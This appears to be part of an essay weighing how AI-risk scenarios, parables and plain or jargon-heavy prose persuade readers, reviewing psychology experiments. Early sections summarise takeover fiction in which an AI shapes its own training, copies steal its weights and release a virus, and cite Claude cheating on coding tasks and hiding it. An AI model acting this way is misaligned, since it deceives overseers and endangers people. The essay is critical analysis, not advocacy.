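Readers can learn from a parable about talking sparrows without believing the story, but scenarios present events that could really happen, so it matters how likely those events are.

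In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario they presented as their best guess. The fictional company OpenBrain trains a series of increasingly capable AI agents, China steals one of them, and researchers find signs that a later one is working against them. Readers choose between two endings. If OpenBrain keeps racing, its AIs eventually kill humanity with biological weapons. If it slows down, its researchers build systems whose reasoning they can follow, and humanity survives with a small group of people in charge.

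Sable's story has no dates. The company Galvanic has Sable work through a test overnight, and half of Sable's safeguards fail as its thinking changes. Sable shapes its answers so that the next round of training will make all its future copies coordinate. Those copies steal Sable's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), raise money through scams and freelance work, and later engineer a virus that causes twelve kinds of cancer and kills a tenth of humanity. Three years later, Sable makes itself superintelligent and turns the planet into factories, solar panels and space probes. According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a real prediction of what would happen if people let such a scenario begin. They say on the book's website that they chose the setup because it is "plausible and easy to write".

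Details like the twelve cancers make a story vivid, but each one also makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. The reason is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an AI will take permanent control of the world. She also thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an AI taking control would use an engineered virus, and a 10 percent chance that such a virus would work by causing cancer.

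| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes permanent control | | 10% |
| It does so with an engineered virus | 10% × 0.3 | 3% |
| The virus causes cancer | 3% × 0.1 | 0.3% |

The full story is about 33 times less likely than the general claim, but many people have the opposite intuition. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example in 1983. One group of forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between the Soviet Union and the United States would then break down. Another group estimated the probability of the breakdown alone, and gave lower estimates than the first group. The invasion supplied a reason for the breakdown, which made the longer story feel more likely.

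Sceptics can make the reverse mistake and reject the general claim because one detail is implausible. If the reader in the example decides that an engineered virus could never work, her estimate should fall from 10 percent to no less than 7, since an AI might take control in other ways. In the LessWrong thread, someone argues that security teams would trace the messages between Sable's copies. That may well be right, but hiding the messages better would fix the story. The same person also objects that Sable's drive to keep its current priorities has too little connection to its decision to build a swarm that consumes galaxies. This objection is more serious because that connection is part of the argument, so rewriting the details wouldn't answer it.

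The video channel AI in Context retold the book's Sable story and lists its changes in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its makers simplified or cut several plot points to fit the story and the book's core arguments into 40 minutes, and they also made Sable more like current AI systems. If the argument is equally strong in both versions, it doesn't depend on the details they changed.

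Detail helps readers judge a writer's reliability. They can check the dates in *AI 2027* against events and count misses against the forecast, which they can't do with a fable about owls.

### Fiction as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky himself warned against arguing from stories. He recalls that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Novelists and screenwriters choose events because they make a good story, so those events are not a fair sample of real ones. A storyteller also has to commit to one course of events and can't spread probability over many, as an analyst would. In *The Perils of Parables*, the blogger cowtrix extends the complaint to parables, which he considers excellent at holding people's interest but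 poor at helping them judge an idea objectively.

In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the story as an attempt to "give life to" arguments they make in Part I. This is a good defence of any story if the premises it supplies are supported elsewhere and readers see that support.

By that standard the paperclip maximiser is mostly sound. Bostrom used it as one example in a longer discussion of how the design of a machine's goals could go wrong, and in a 2012 paper he argued separately that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. The sparrow fable also accompanies a book-length argument for why a superintelligence might be dangerous and hard to control, and a reader could skip the fable without missing any of that argument. But someone who hears either story from a friend gets the premises without the arguments for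 them, and may mistake the paperclip machine for a prediction.

The defence is weaker for the nest parable. Readers have to go back to chapter 4 for its missing premise. Barnett and colleagues count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens in that chapter and more than 1,400 on the imaginary chatbot Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research" on whether trained AIs have alien motives. The book does mention real incidents, though, such as Anthropic's Claude cheating on coding problems and then hiding it when told to stop. Its online appendix lists more, and Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour in them looks human, not alien. Whoever is right, the incidents can count as evidence in a way that Mink cannot, because Yudkowsky and Soares decided how Mink would behave.

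The clearest case of fictional evidence is another comparison in the appendix. Some people hope that AI will improve slowly enough for developers to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that enslaved dragons would roast their masters once they had grown up, however long that took. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to tame. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it wouldn't, which is the point in dispute. Barnett and colleagues offer a counterexample that is also hypothetical, in which genetic engineers make a line of people smarter over many generations, with time to correct problems at every stage. Their stronger evidence is the record of language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much better at following instructions as OpenAI found and fixed their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this record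 covers only systems too weak to resist correction.

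## Reading level in experiments on other subjects

Psychologists have tested the effects of difficult wording in admissions essays, flood warnings, descriptions of surgical robots and arguments about British politics, but hardly ever in texts about AI risk. Their results are indirect evidence about AI risk texts, but they show how easier prose could change what people believe and roughly how large the changes are.

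### How easier prose could change belief

The most obvious way for easier wording to change beliefs is by helping readers understand the argument. A reader who can't decode "optimizers instrumentally converge upon acquiring resources" can't consider that reason for worrying about such machines unless someone puts it plainly. But this effect is limited to people who understand the plain text and would not have understood the difficult one, and there may be few of them. In the Google experiment, simplified texts raised accuracy on comprehension questions by 3.9 points. Suppose that understanding a key step raises someone's estimate of the risk by 10 percentage points, and that simplification lets 4 more readers in 100 understand it. The average estimate then rises by only 0.4 points. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effect is d = 0.016, and detecting it would take about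 61,000 readers per group. The gain would be larger if the original were as hard to understand as the sentence about optimizers. Understanding can also lower belief, because some readers will follow the argument for the first time and find it weak.

Processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to take in, can also affect what readers believe. People find familiar statements easy to process, and statements they have heard before are often true, so they come to treat ease as a sign of truth. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a review of 40 articles, includes an experiment in which people judged rhyming proverbs more accurate than versions that didn't rhyme. The rhyme added no evidence, but readers attributed their pleasure in the wording to the claim itself.

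Ease of reading may also affect how readers see themselves. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* reports that people who read technical terms identified less with the science community, and in turn reported less interest and understanding, even when the terms were defined. Hillary Shulman, a communication researcher at Ohio State University, says in *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (Ohio State News) that people who struggle with jargon start to argue against what they are reading. If so, plain prose persuades partly because readers argue against it less.

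Difficult writing could also help a writer. Readers know that experts use long words and that some subjects are hard, so they may take a difficult text as a sign that its author knows more than they do.

### Long words and the author's reputation

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2005) tested whether long words impress people. He polled 110 Stanford students, and 86 percent admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then ran five small experiments on other Stanford students. In the first, he replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives in admissions essays with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus, and asked readers whether they would admit the applicant.

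| Difference between versions | Readers | Judgement | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesaurus words in admissions essays | 71 | Confidence in admitting the applicant, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Two translations of Descartes, with his name given | 39 in both Descartes rows | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translations, with no name given | | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
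| Shorter words in a sociology abstract | 85 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| A font that is hard to read | 51 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Faint printing from a printer low on toner | 27 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the sociology experiment, Oppenheimer used a thesaurus to replace long words with short ones, and readers thought better of the author (d = 0.44). This answers the objection that readers in the first experiment may have marked the essays down for clumsiness, since a thesaurus often supplies words that don't quite fit. Faint printing had the opposite effect to other kinds of difficulty, and readers thought better of the author when the text was harder to read. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could see the printer was to blame, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected.

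Oppenheimer's results are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. He reports the main effects in the first two experiments as significant at the 5 percent level, but his test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06, both above that threshold. A separate test for a trend across the three versions of the admissions essays is narrowly significant. All the readers were students at a selective university. Oppenheimer also warns that the results apply to needless complexity, since a long word is sometimes the most precise one. He measured what readers thought of a text's author, not whether they believed what the author wrote.

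Later results partly contradicted his findings. In 2024 the communication researcher David Markowitz had the language model GPT-4 write simple summaries of scientific papers, and compared them with the journal's published lay summaries. People who read the simple summaries understood the papers better, and judged the scientists more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. For a warning about AI, it probably matters more that readers trust the author than that they think the author is intelligent, so Markowitz's result still favours plain wording.

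### Jargon about new technology

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to AI in subject matter. In it, 650 American adults read three short paragraphs, one each on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph explained how the technology worked and described possible risks. Half the participants read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the others read versions with simpler wording in place of those terms.

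Readers found the texts with jargon harder, rating them 4.57 for ease on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.27 for the plain versions, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Some participants could move the cursor over a term to see a definition, but this made no detectable difference to the ratings. Bullock and colleagues conclude that jargon does harm beyond its effect on comprehension. But they didn't test comprehension, and some readers may never have opened the definitions.

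The later effects were much smaller. Bullock and colleagues estimated how much jargon affected attitudes because it made the text feel harder to read. Through this route, removing jargon lowered resistance to the message by 0.21 points, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The lower resistance in turn reduced the perceived risk of the technologies by 0.11 points and raised support for them by 0.08 points, each less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The researchers call the effect on risk large because their model explains 20 percent of the differences in perceived risk. Most of that 20 percent comes from the tendency of people who resisted the message to also see more risk in the technologies.

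The order of the questions also makes it hard to tell whether resistance raised perceived risk. The proposed explanation is that jargon makes the text harder to read, the difficulty makes readers resist the message, and resistance raises perceived risk. But participants rated the risk of each technology straight after reading its paragraph and answered the questions about resistance only at the end. Someone who already distrusted self-driving cars could have resisted the message for that reason. The experiment gives good evidence that jargon makes text feel difficult, but only suggestive evidence for the later steps. The paper on self-perceptions also had 650 participants and may have used the same people, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

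### When jargon makes an explanation more satisfying

Other researchers have found that people like jargon. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), Cruz and Lombrozo used nine experiments on 6,698 people to investigate why. According to Rogers and Shulman in *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (2025), participants rated explanations that were either complete or circular, and written in either plain language or jargon. The circular explanations repeated the conclusion as one of the reasons.

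Jargon could make explanations more satisfying even though people found them harder to understand. According to Cruz and Lombrozo, readers notice a gap in an incomplete explanation and assume the unfamiliar term fills it. For example, most people would see that "advanced AI will seek power because it will try to gain control" is circular. If a writer says instead that advanced AI will seek power "because of instrumental convergence", they may suppose that the phrase names a mechanism experts have worked out. The phrase does refer to an argument, but the sentence doesn't give it. Participants who first tried to write an explanation themselves were less impressed by poor explanations with jargon.

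This helps reconcile the findings. Jargon makes a text harder to read and adds little to an explanation that already works, but it can hide a missing step in one that doesn't. Plain wording lets readers see what is missing, so they may justifiably believe an incomplete argument less.

Easy texts carry a different danger, which the psychologist Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues call the easiness effect. In experiments they published from 2012 onwards, laypeople agreed more with scientific claims after reading easy texts, and felt less need to consult an expert before judging the claims. In a 2017 study that used real articles, readers agreed more, and were more confident in their agreement, after reading articles written for the public than after reading articles written for specialists. Besides using simpler vocabulary, popular articles usually leave out detail and doubt. In *Jargon avoidance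 in the public communication of science*, Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025) examine whether avoiding jargon does harm as well as good for this reason.

The easiness effect should help a reassuring text about AI as much as an alarming one. Someone who reads a simple case for catastrophe and then a simple rebuttal may find each convincing in turn, and feel no need to ask a specialist which is right. Any resulting change in belief could be short-lived.

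### Plain warnings may be less frightening

Most research on fluency has looked at messages meant to make people like something. A writer who warns of a danger wants readers both to believe the warning and to see its subject as dangerous, and making the text easier to read could help with the first aim but hinder the second. Readers should find the claim more believable if they attribute the feeling of ease to it, but if they attribute that feeling to the technology, the technology should seem more familiar and so less threatening.

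The best-known evidence for the effect on fear is a 2009 study by the psychologists Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz, in which people judged invented food additives more harmful when the names were hard to pronounce. In 2017 Štěpán Bahník and Marek Vranka tried to extend the result with newly invented names, but they found the effect only when the difficult names were also longer. The original result may therefore have depended on the particular names Song and Schwarz chose. Experiments that use a single pair of texts have the same problem.

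Bullock and colleagues found a small effect on perceived risk in the same direction as the 2009 study, and their result doesn't depend on invented names. One of their questions was whether a technology posed "a serious threat to human safety", which is close to what a researcher on AI risk might ask. But their paragraphs introduced a technology and included only a sentence or so on its risks, whereas a warning uses most of its words to argue that something is dangerous.

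*Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) tested jargon in warnings. In March and April 2020, 393 Americans read a text about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy. The main passage contained either twenty technical terms or simpler replacements. Jargon made the flood and policy texts feel harder but had no detectable effect on how hard the COVID-19 text felt. Shulman and Bullock suggest that people will work at difficult prose when the matter is urgent. Alternatively, readers may have already learned the vocabulary from weeks of news coverage. Either explanation might apply to AI risk if the subject stays in the headlines.

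For each point easier that readers found the texts, they rated the threat to society 0.19 points higher and the threat to themselves 0.39 points lower. A writer about AI risk would fear roughly this result, in which people accept that the danger exists but feel less exposed to it. These are only correlations, because Shulman and Bullock randomly assigned jargon, not how easy the texts felt. For example, people who were already anxious about floods may have found it harder to concentrate on the text.

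The same results are a larger problem for advice against jargon. Shulman and Bullock divide the effect of jargon into a part that comes from making the text feel harder and a remainder. Their conclusion that jargon reduced persuasion on the two less urgent topics uses only the first part. The table averages the first part over the three topics and adds the remainder.

| Rating on a seven-point scale | Effect of jargon through difficulty | Remaining effect of jargon | Sum |
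|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the message | −0.11 | +0.35 | +0.24 |
| Resistance to the message | +0.20 | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| Threat to society | −0.07 | +0.33 | +0.26 |
| Threat to oneself | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

The figures suggest that readers found the versions with jargon slightly more credible and judged the threats in them slightly greater. The sums for credibility are positive even for floods and policy separately. The sums are rough, because the calculation uses the same remaining effect for every topic and the sample was small, but they fit the idea that technical terms signal expertise. A writer who replaces those terms makes the text somewhat easier to read but may lose some authority, and in this experiment the loss appears to have been larger than the gain.

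### Dense arguments can still persuade

Studies of AI-written arguments also suggest that difficult prose needn't weaken persuasion. In Carrasco-Farré's comparison, the chatbot's harder prose persuaded people about as well as the human arguments. Its moral language may have helped, but he also suggests that readers may take the effort a text demands as a sign of its substance. Both sets of arguments were at about the level of someone finishing school or starting university, so the comparison included no very plain text. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise the underlying data because people who read human arguments were much more likely to have taken part more than once. They also object that Anthropic's analysis compared human and AI arguments across different claims instead of within each claim.

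Chen and colleagues instructed their chatbot to write at an eighth-grade reading level while arguing that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower tuition fees. In an experiment with 5,198 people, the chatbot raised support for immigrants' access to such benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher raised it by 0.35. After five weeks, a little over half of each effect remained. The experiment shows that plain prose can change opinions for weeks, but not how much the reading level contributed, because the chatbot was also instructed to listen, show compassion and answer objections.

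*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion, found that the amount of information a model gives matters a good deal. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, 27 percent more. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than those told simply to be persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

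Reading level is different from information density. Twenty facts in twenty short sentences are easy to read but dense, while a single long sentence about optimizers can be hard to read and contain little information. Hackenburg and colleagues' results count against simplifying a text by removing its evidence, but they don't favour difficult prose, because the study didn't vary reading level. Cutting the details of five safety incidents from an AI-risk article to lower its grade level may make it easier to read but less persuasive. The results come mainly from conversations, in which a model can answer each person's objections, but a fixed 200-word message from a language model also had a substantial effect, moving opinion by about 7 points.

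*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested the importance of information more directly. It compared language models with champion debaters, among others. The models were more persuasive than the debaters, but they also wrote more, with almost 300 words per reply compared with about 54. When the researchers limited a model to replies of human length at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limit changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. In a separate analysis, however, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

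### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. The researchers rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of those were inaccurate.

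The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that a model trying to produce as many facts as possible runs short of true ones. A human writer with enough good evidence doesn't have to give up accuracy to make more claims, or at least not as soon.

People in the 2026 experiments were poor at telling false claims from true ones. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If this holds for articles about AI risk, readers' reports that an article persuaded and informed them are almost no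 evidence of whether it was right. An experimenter would have to check the facts in each version separately.

Most of the change in opinion also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An experiment on AI risk that asks for opinions only right after reading could therefore measure an effect several times larger than the one that lasts, whichever style of prose it tests.

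## Stories, parables and metaphors in experiments on other subjects

Readers of a parable follow characters through events before they consider what those events mean for AI. Psychologists have several theories about how this could change beliefs, and have tested stories about cancer screening, immigration, mental illness and school boundaries. Most of the stories were films, radio dramas or accounts of people's own lives, so the results are only indirect evidence about parables such as the one about the sparrows.

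### How following a story could change beliefs

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) define narrative transportation as absorption in a story that combines attention, mental images and feelings. Transported readers may not notice someone coming into the room. Green and Brock suggest that these readers also lose sight of facts that contradict the story, and that its events start to seem like something they have lived through. Both effects could make readers more likely to accept what the story implies.

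In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, people read a true story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Those who were more absorbed in the story held beliefs closer to the ones it implied. This is only a correlation, and people who already feared such attacks may have found the story more gripping. In the fourth experiment, which used a different story, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers also agreed less with what the story implied. That is better evidence of cause and effect, although the instructions may also have made people read more critically.

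Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference, so a parable may not be less persuasive for being openly invented. The sparrow fable's bigger problem is that it is only about a page long and says almost nothing about any of the birds. If stories persuade by absorbing readers, the fable should have little effect, and the much longer story of Sable should have more.

Absorption could even make a parable less effective. Green and Brock distinguish transportation, in which readers attend only to the story, from careful thought about an argument, in which people compare it with what they already know. Readers of the sparrow fable need to make that kind of comparison to match its events to what AI companies are doing. A reader who attended only to the story might remember the owl's egg but learn nothing about AI.

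The communication researchers Michael Slater and Donna Rouner proposed in 2002 that stories persuade by reducing counter-arguing, or thinking up objections to a message. Their reasoning, as Oschatz and Marker (2020) explain in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, is that people tend to resist when they feel pressed to change their minds, but viewers absorbed in a drama or attached to its characters may not notice the attempt to persuade them.

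Parables don't hide their arguments well. Readers who reach chapter 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* know from the title that the aliens and their nests stand for something, and the LessWrong reader who objected to the passage as a counting argument responded in the way Slater and Rouner say stories prevent. But a parable might still delay objections. A reader who would reject the claim that AI companies are reckless may agree that the sparrows are reckless before she sees the connection. She then has to criticise the companies too or explain why their case is different, and Slater and Rouner's theory doesn't predict which she will do.

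Psychological distance is how remote an event feels in time, place, social connection or likelihood. People tend to think about distant events abstractly, so a story that makes a danger concrete might also make it feel closer. The sparrows are easy to picture, but they live in no particular place or time, and nothing in their story concerns the reader's own life. A scenario in which an AI empties the reader's bank account next spring should make the danger feel much closer. If concern depends mostly on distance, parables could improve understanding without increasing concern.

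### How much a story adds to a plain message

Estimates of how well stories persuade depend heavily on what the comparison group sees. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled experiments that compared a story with a control condition, such as no message. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 63 such comparisons for films, television and radio. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of storytelling, because a film about HIV may change viewers' beliefs by giving them facts they didn't know.

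Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies that compared the effects of a story and a non-narrative message, both immediately afterwards and later. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, pooled 25 studies of health messages. The table gives all the results as standardised effects, converted from correlations where needed, with 95 percent intervals where available.

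| Meta-analysis | Comparison group | Outcome | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard | No story | Beliefs | 0.35 |
| Braddock and Dillard | No story | Attitudes | 0.39 |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | All outcomes | 0.24 (0.14 to 0.33) |
| Rahmani and colleagues | No message or an unrelated one | Beliefs | 0.32 (0.08 to 0.55) |
| Shen and colleagues | Non-narrative message | All outcomes | 0.13 |
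| Oschatz and Marker | Non-narrative message | All outcomes | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.24) |
| Oschatz and Marker | Non-narrative message | Attitudes | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.30) |
| Oschatz and Marker | Non-narrative message | Beliefs | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.17) |

Stories changed beliefs when compared with no message, but Oschatz and Marker found that plain messages changed beliefs about as much as stories did. Stories had a larger effect than plain messages on attitudes and intentions. Only five of the 14 studies they reviewed measured beliefs immediately afterwards, and nearly all 14 were about health, so a modest advantage for stories on beliefs remains possible. But writers on AI risk most often want to change beliefs, and these results give little reason to expect a parable to do that better than a plain statement.

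Rahmani and colleagues also compared stories directly with non-narrative messages, but they had only 14 comparisons and found no significant difference on any outcome. Their estimate for attitudes is 0.44, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.43, too wide to be useful. In *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, Zebregs and colleagues (2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. This agrees with Oschatz and Marker about intentions but not about attitudes. One possible reason for the disagreement is that statistics are stronger evidence than the average non-narrative message contains.

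The effects also vary a good deal from study to study. Oschatz and Marker estimate that about 64 percent of the variation in the immediate results came from real differences between studies or outcomes, and the rest from chance. Researchers have mostly been unable to explain those differences. Shen and colleagues, for example, found that audio and video stories persuaded people but printed stories had no significant effect. In Oschatz and Marker's data, printed stories had the larger effect (0.23, compared with 0.08 for audio and video), though that gap could easily be due to chance.

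In Oschatz and Marker's data, invented stories had about the same advantage over plain messages as true stories did, both immediately afterwards (0.07 and 0.09) and on later tests (0.08 and 0.11). Oschatz and Marker conclude that only true stories still beat plain messages on the later tests. That makes too much of a small gap, because the later interval for invented stories (−0.002 to 0.168) only just includes zero. The figure of 0.07 may be the nearest available guide to what a parable would add to a plain text. An experiment would need about 3,200 readers per group to detect an effect of that size.

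Transportation, or absorption in a story, explains little of the advantage stories have over plain messages. Stories absorbed people more than plain messages did, but people who were more absorbed were only slightly more persuaded. In Oschatz and Marker's model, transportation accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.14 advantage. This estimate is uncertain because few studies measured transportation, but it gives writers little reason to worry that a parable is too short to absorb anyone.

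Oschatz and Marker also report that the advantage lasts, because it was 0.16 on later tests, taken an average of 62 days after the story. But another of their results, a slope of −0.002 between the size of the advantage and the number of days since the story, suggests that it fades. They describe this slope as close to zero, but if it is the change per day, as their description implies, the advantage would shrink by about 0.12 in two months and almost disappear. Rahmani and colleagues note that effects declined in almost every study that measured them both early and late. The same happened to changes in opinion after conversations with chatbots.

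These experiments can't show whether people would choose to read a story, or keep reading it, because participants usually have to finish whatever they are given. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract large and varied audiences. If so, a parable could be worth including even if it persuades no better than the paragraph it replaces, because more people would reach the argument.

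### When a story weakens good evidence

Whether a story helps may also depend on how strong the facts are. In 2020 the marketing researchers Rebecca Krause and Derek Rucker described an invented mobile phone to American adults, using either impressive or unimpressive facts. For example, the phone could survive a fall of up to 30 feet in one version and only 3 feet in the other. Some people read the facts alone, and others read a story that contained them. The story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less persuasive. Krause and Rucker argue that people following a story think less about the facts in it, so they miss the flaws of weak facts and the force of strong ones.

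The result may not carry over from an advertisement to a warning about AI, since few people have firm opinions about an imaginary phone. If it does, a warning would be more persuasive if it plainly described how Anthropic's Claude cheated on coding problems and then hid it, and used parables only for steps in the argument that have no direct evidence. But this would also hide where the argument is weakest.

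### Metaphors

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, often in a single word. Calling the development of advanced AI a "race", for example, implies that there will be a winner. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard pooled experiments on metaphor in 2002 and found that metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive than literal ones, with a correlation of 0.07, or a standardised effect of about 0.14. A 2018 meta-analysis by Stephanie Van Stee also found a small advantage.

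Sopory and Dillard's correlation was highest, at 0.42, when a message used a single new metaphor, placed early and not extended, about a subject that people already knew well. Few experiments met all of these conditions, so this figure is much less reliable than the overall average. Parables about AI don't meet all of them either. They often come early in a text, but they extend one comparison over a whole story, and most lay readers don't know the subject well.

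In 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported the best-known experiments on metaphor. People read a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. It described crime as either a beast preying on the city or a virus infecting it, and both versions gave the same statistics. When asked what the city should do, about three-quarters of those who had read about a beast suggested tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who had read about a virus. Hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor when explaining their answer, and most pointed to the statistics.

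The experiments had no version without a metaphor, so they couldn't show whether the beast made people tougher or the virus made them more lenient. Gerard Steen and colleagues added a neutral version in 2014, and in two of their four experiments they also asked for people's preferences before they read the text. They found no effect of the metaphor, but people favoured enforcement more after reading any of the versions. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, and that the metaphors still had an effect once they updated their materials.

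The dispute has not settled how often a single word changes people's reasoning. An experiment that compared only two parables would have the same weakness as the first crime experiments, because both groups could become more worried just from thinking about AI for five minutes.

### Writing a story about one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that stories persuade by making a danger feel close. They had each participant write a story about themselves with help from a language model. Participants first answered questions about their lives. The system used the answers to write an opening scene, predict what would happen to the participant and work out a plot. As participants continued the story, the system suggested short additions, which they could accept or ignore. It never stated the policy argument, and its instructions were to avoid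 metaphors and leave feelings to the writer.

The researchers ran two experiments on American adults. One, on science funding, had 1,007 participants, and those who used the system wrote about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist caused by cuts to training grants. The other, on satellite cybersecurity, had 894 participants and used a story about an attack on satellites that disrupted an ordinary day.

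Each experiment had two comparison groups. One group read a story written by experts, about either a girl cured by a new cancer treatment or a day without satellites. The other group used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the difference in standard deviations between people who wrote about the issue and each comparison group, with 95 percent intervals.

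| Outcome | Comparison group | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness | Expert story | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) |
| Felt closeness | Unrelated writing | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Policy attitudes | Expert story | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) |
| Policy attitudes | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

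Writing about the issue made it feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but attitudes changed much more on satellites than on science funding. Even people with unfavourable views of AI felt closer to the issue after using the system.

The expert stories appear to have made both issues feel closer without clearly changing what people wanted done about them. People who read these stories felt closer to the issue than people who wrote about something unrelated, by 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites. The differences in attitude were only about −0.06 and 0.12, and both could be chance. This may be the more useful result for someone writing a book or an article, who can't build a story around each reader's life. The comparison is imperfect because one group read while the other wrote.

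### Why closeness and attitudes came apart

Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled opinions on science funding. News outlets had covered it about 30 times as much as satellite cybersecurity over the previous two years, and political ideology explained 3.9 percent of the differences in people's attitudes towards it, compared with 0.7 percent for satellite cybersecurity. The writing task also changed attitudes only among people who knew little about science funding, by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert story.

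Another possible reason is that the two experiments measured attitudes differently. In the science funding experiment, the researchers asked how much people had personally benefited from American science in the past decade, and what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health. Imagining a long wait for a doctor gives people little reason to change their answer to the first question, and those who wrote about the wait gave almost the same average rating as those who wrote about something unrelated (3.84 and 3.83 out of 5). The satellite experiment had seven questions, most of them about the importance of the issue, spending on it or votes against cuts. The researchers changed the questions because they couldn't tell whether the first experiment had missed an effect. They report that a closer match between story and questions doesn't seem to explain the different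 results, but this explanation is hard to rule out because the two experiments had no attitude questions in common.

The satellite story may also have taught people more. About a third of the useful comments on what worked in that experiment were about discovering how much of daily life, such as card payments, depends on satellites. Someone who learns that a satellite attack would stop her paying for food has a new reason to support protecting satellites, whether or not the danger feels closer. Compared with the expert story, a change of 0.31 in attitudes towards satellites remained in the researchers' model after they accounted for closeness.

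In the same kind of model for science funding, closeness appears to raise support by 0.33 compared with unrelated writing, while everything else about the task lowers it by 0.23, for a total increase of 0.10. Some people said they became so wrapped up in their own medical problem that they lost sight of funding policy, which could explain part of the drop. But the researchers didn't randomly assign closeness, and people who already support science funding may find it easier to imagine how cuts would affect them. In that case, the model overstates both the effect of closeness and the drop. Across the two experiments, absorption in the story explained almost nothing beyond what closeness did, which fits Oschatz and Marker's result.

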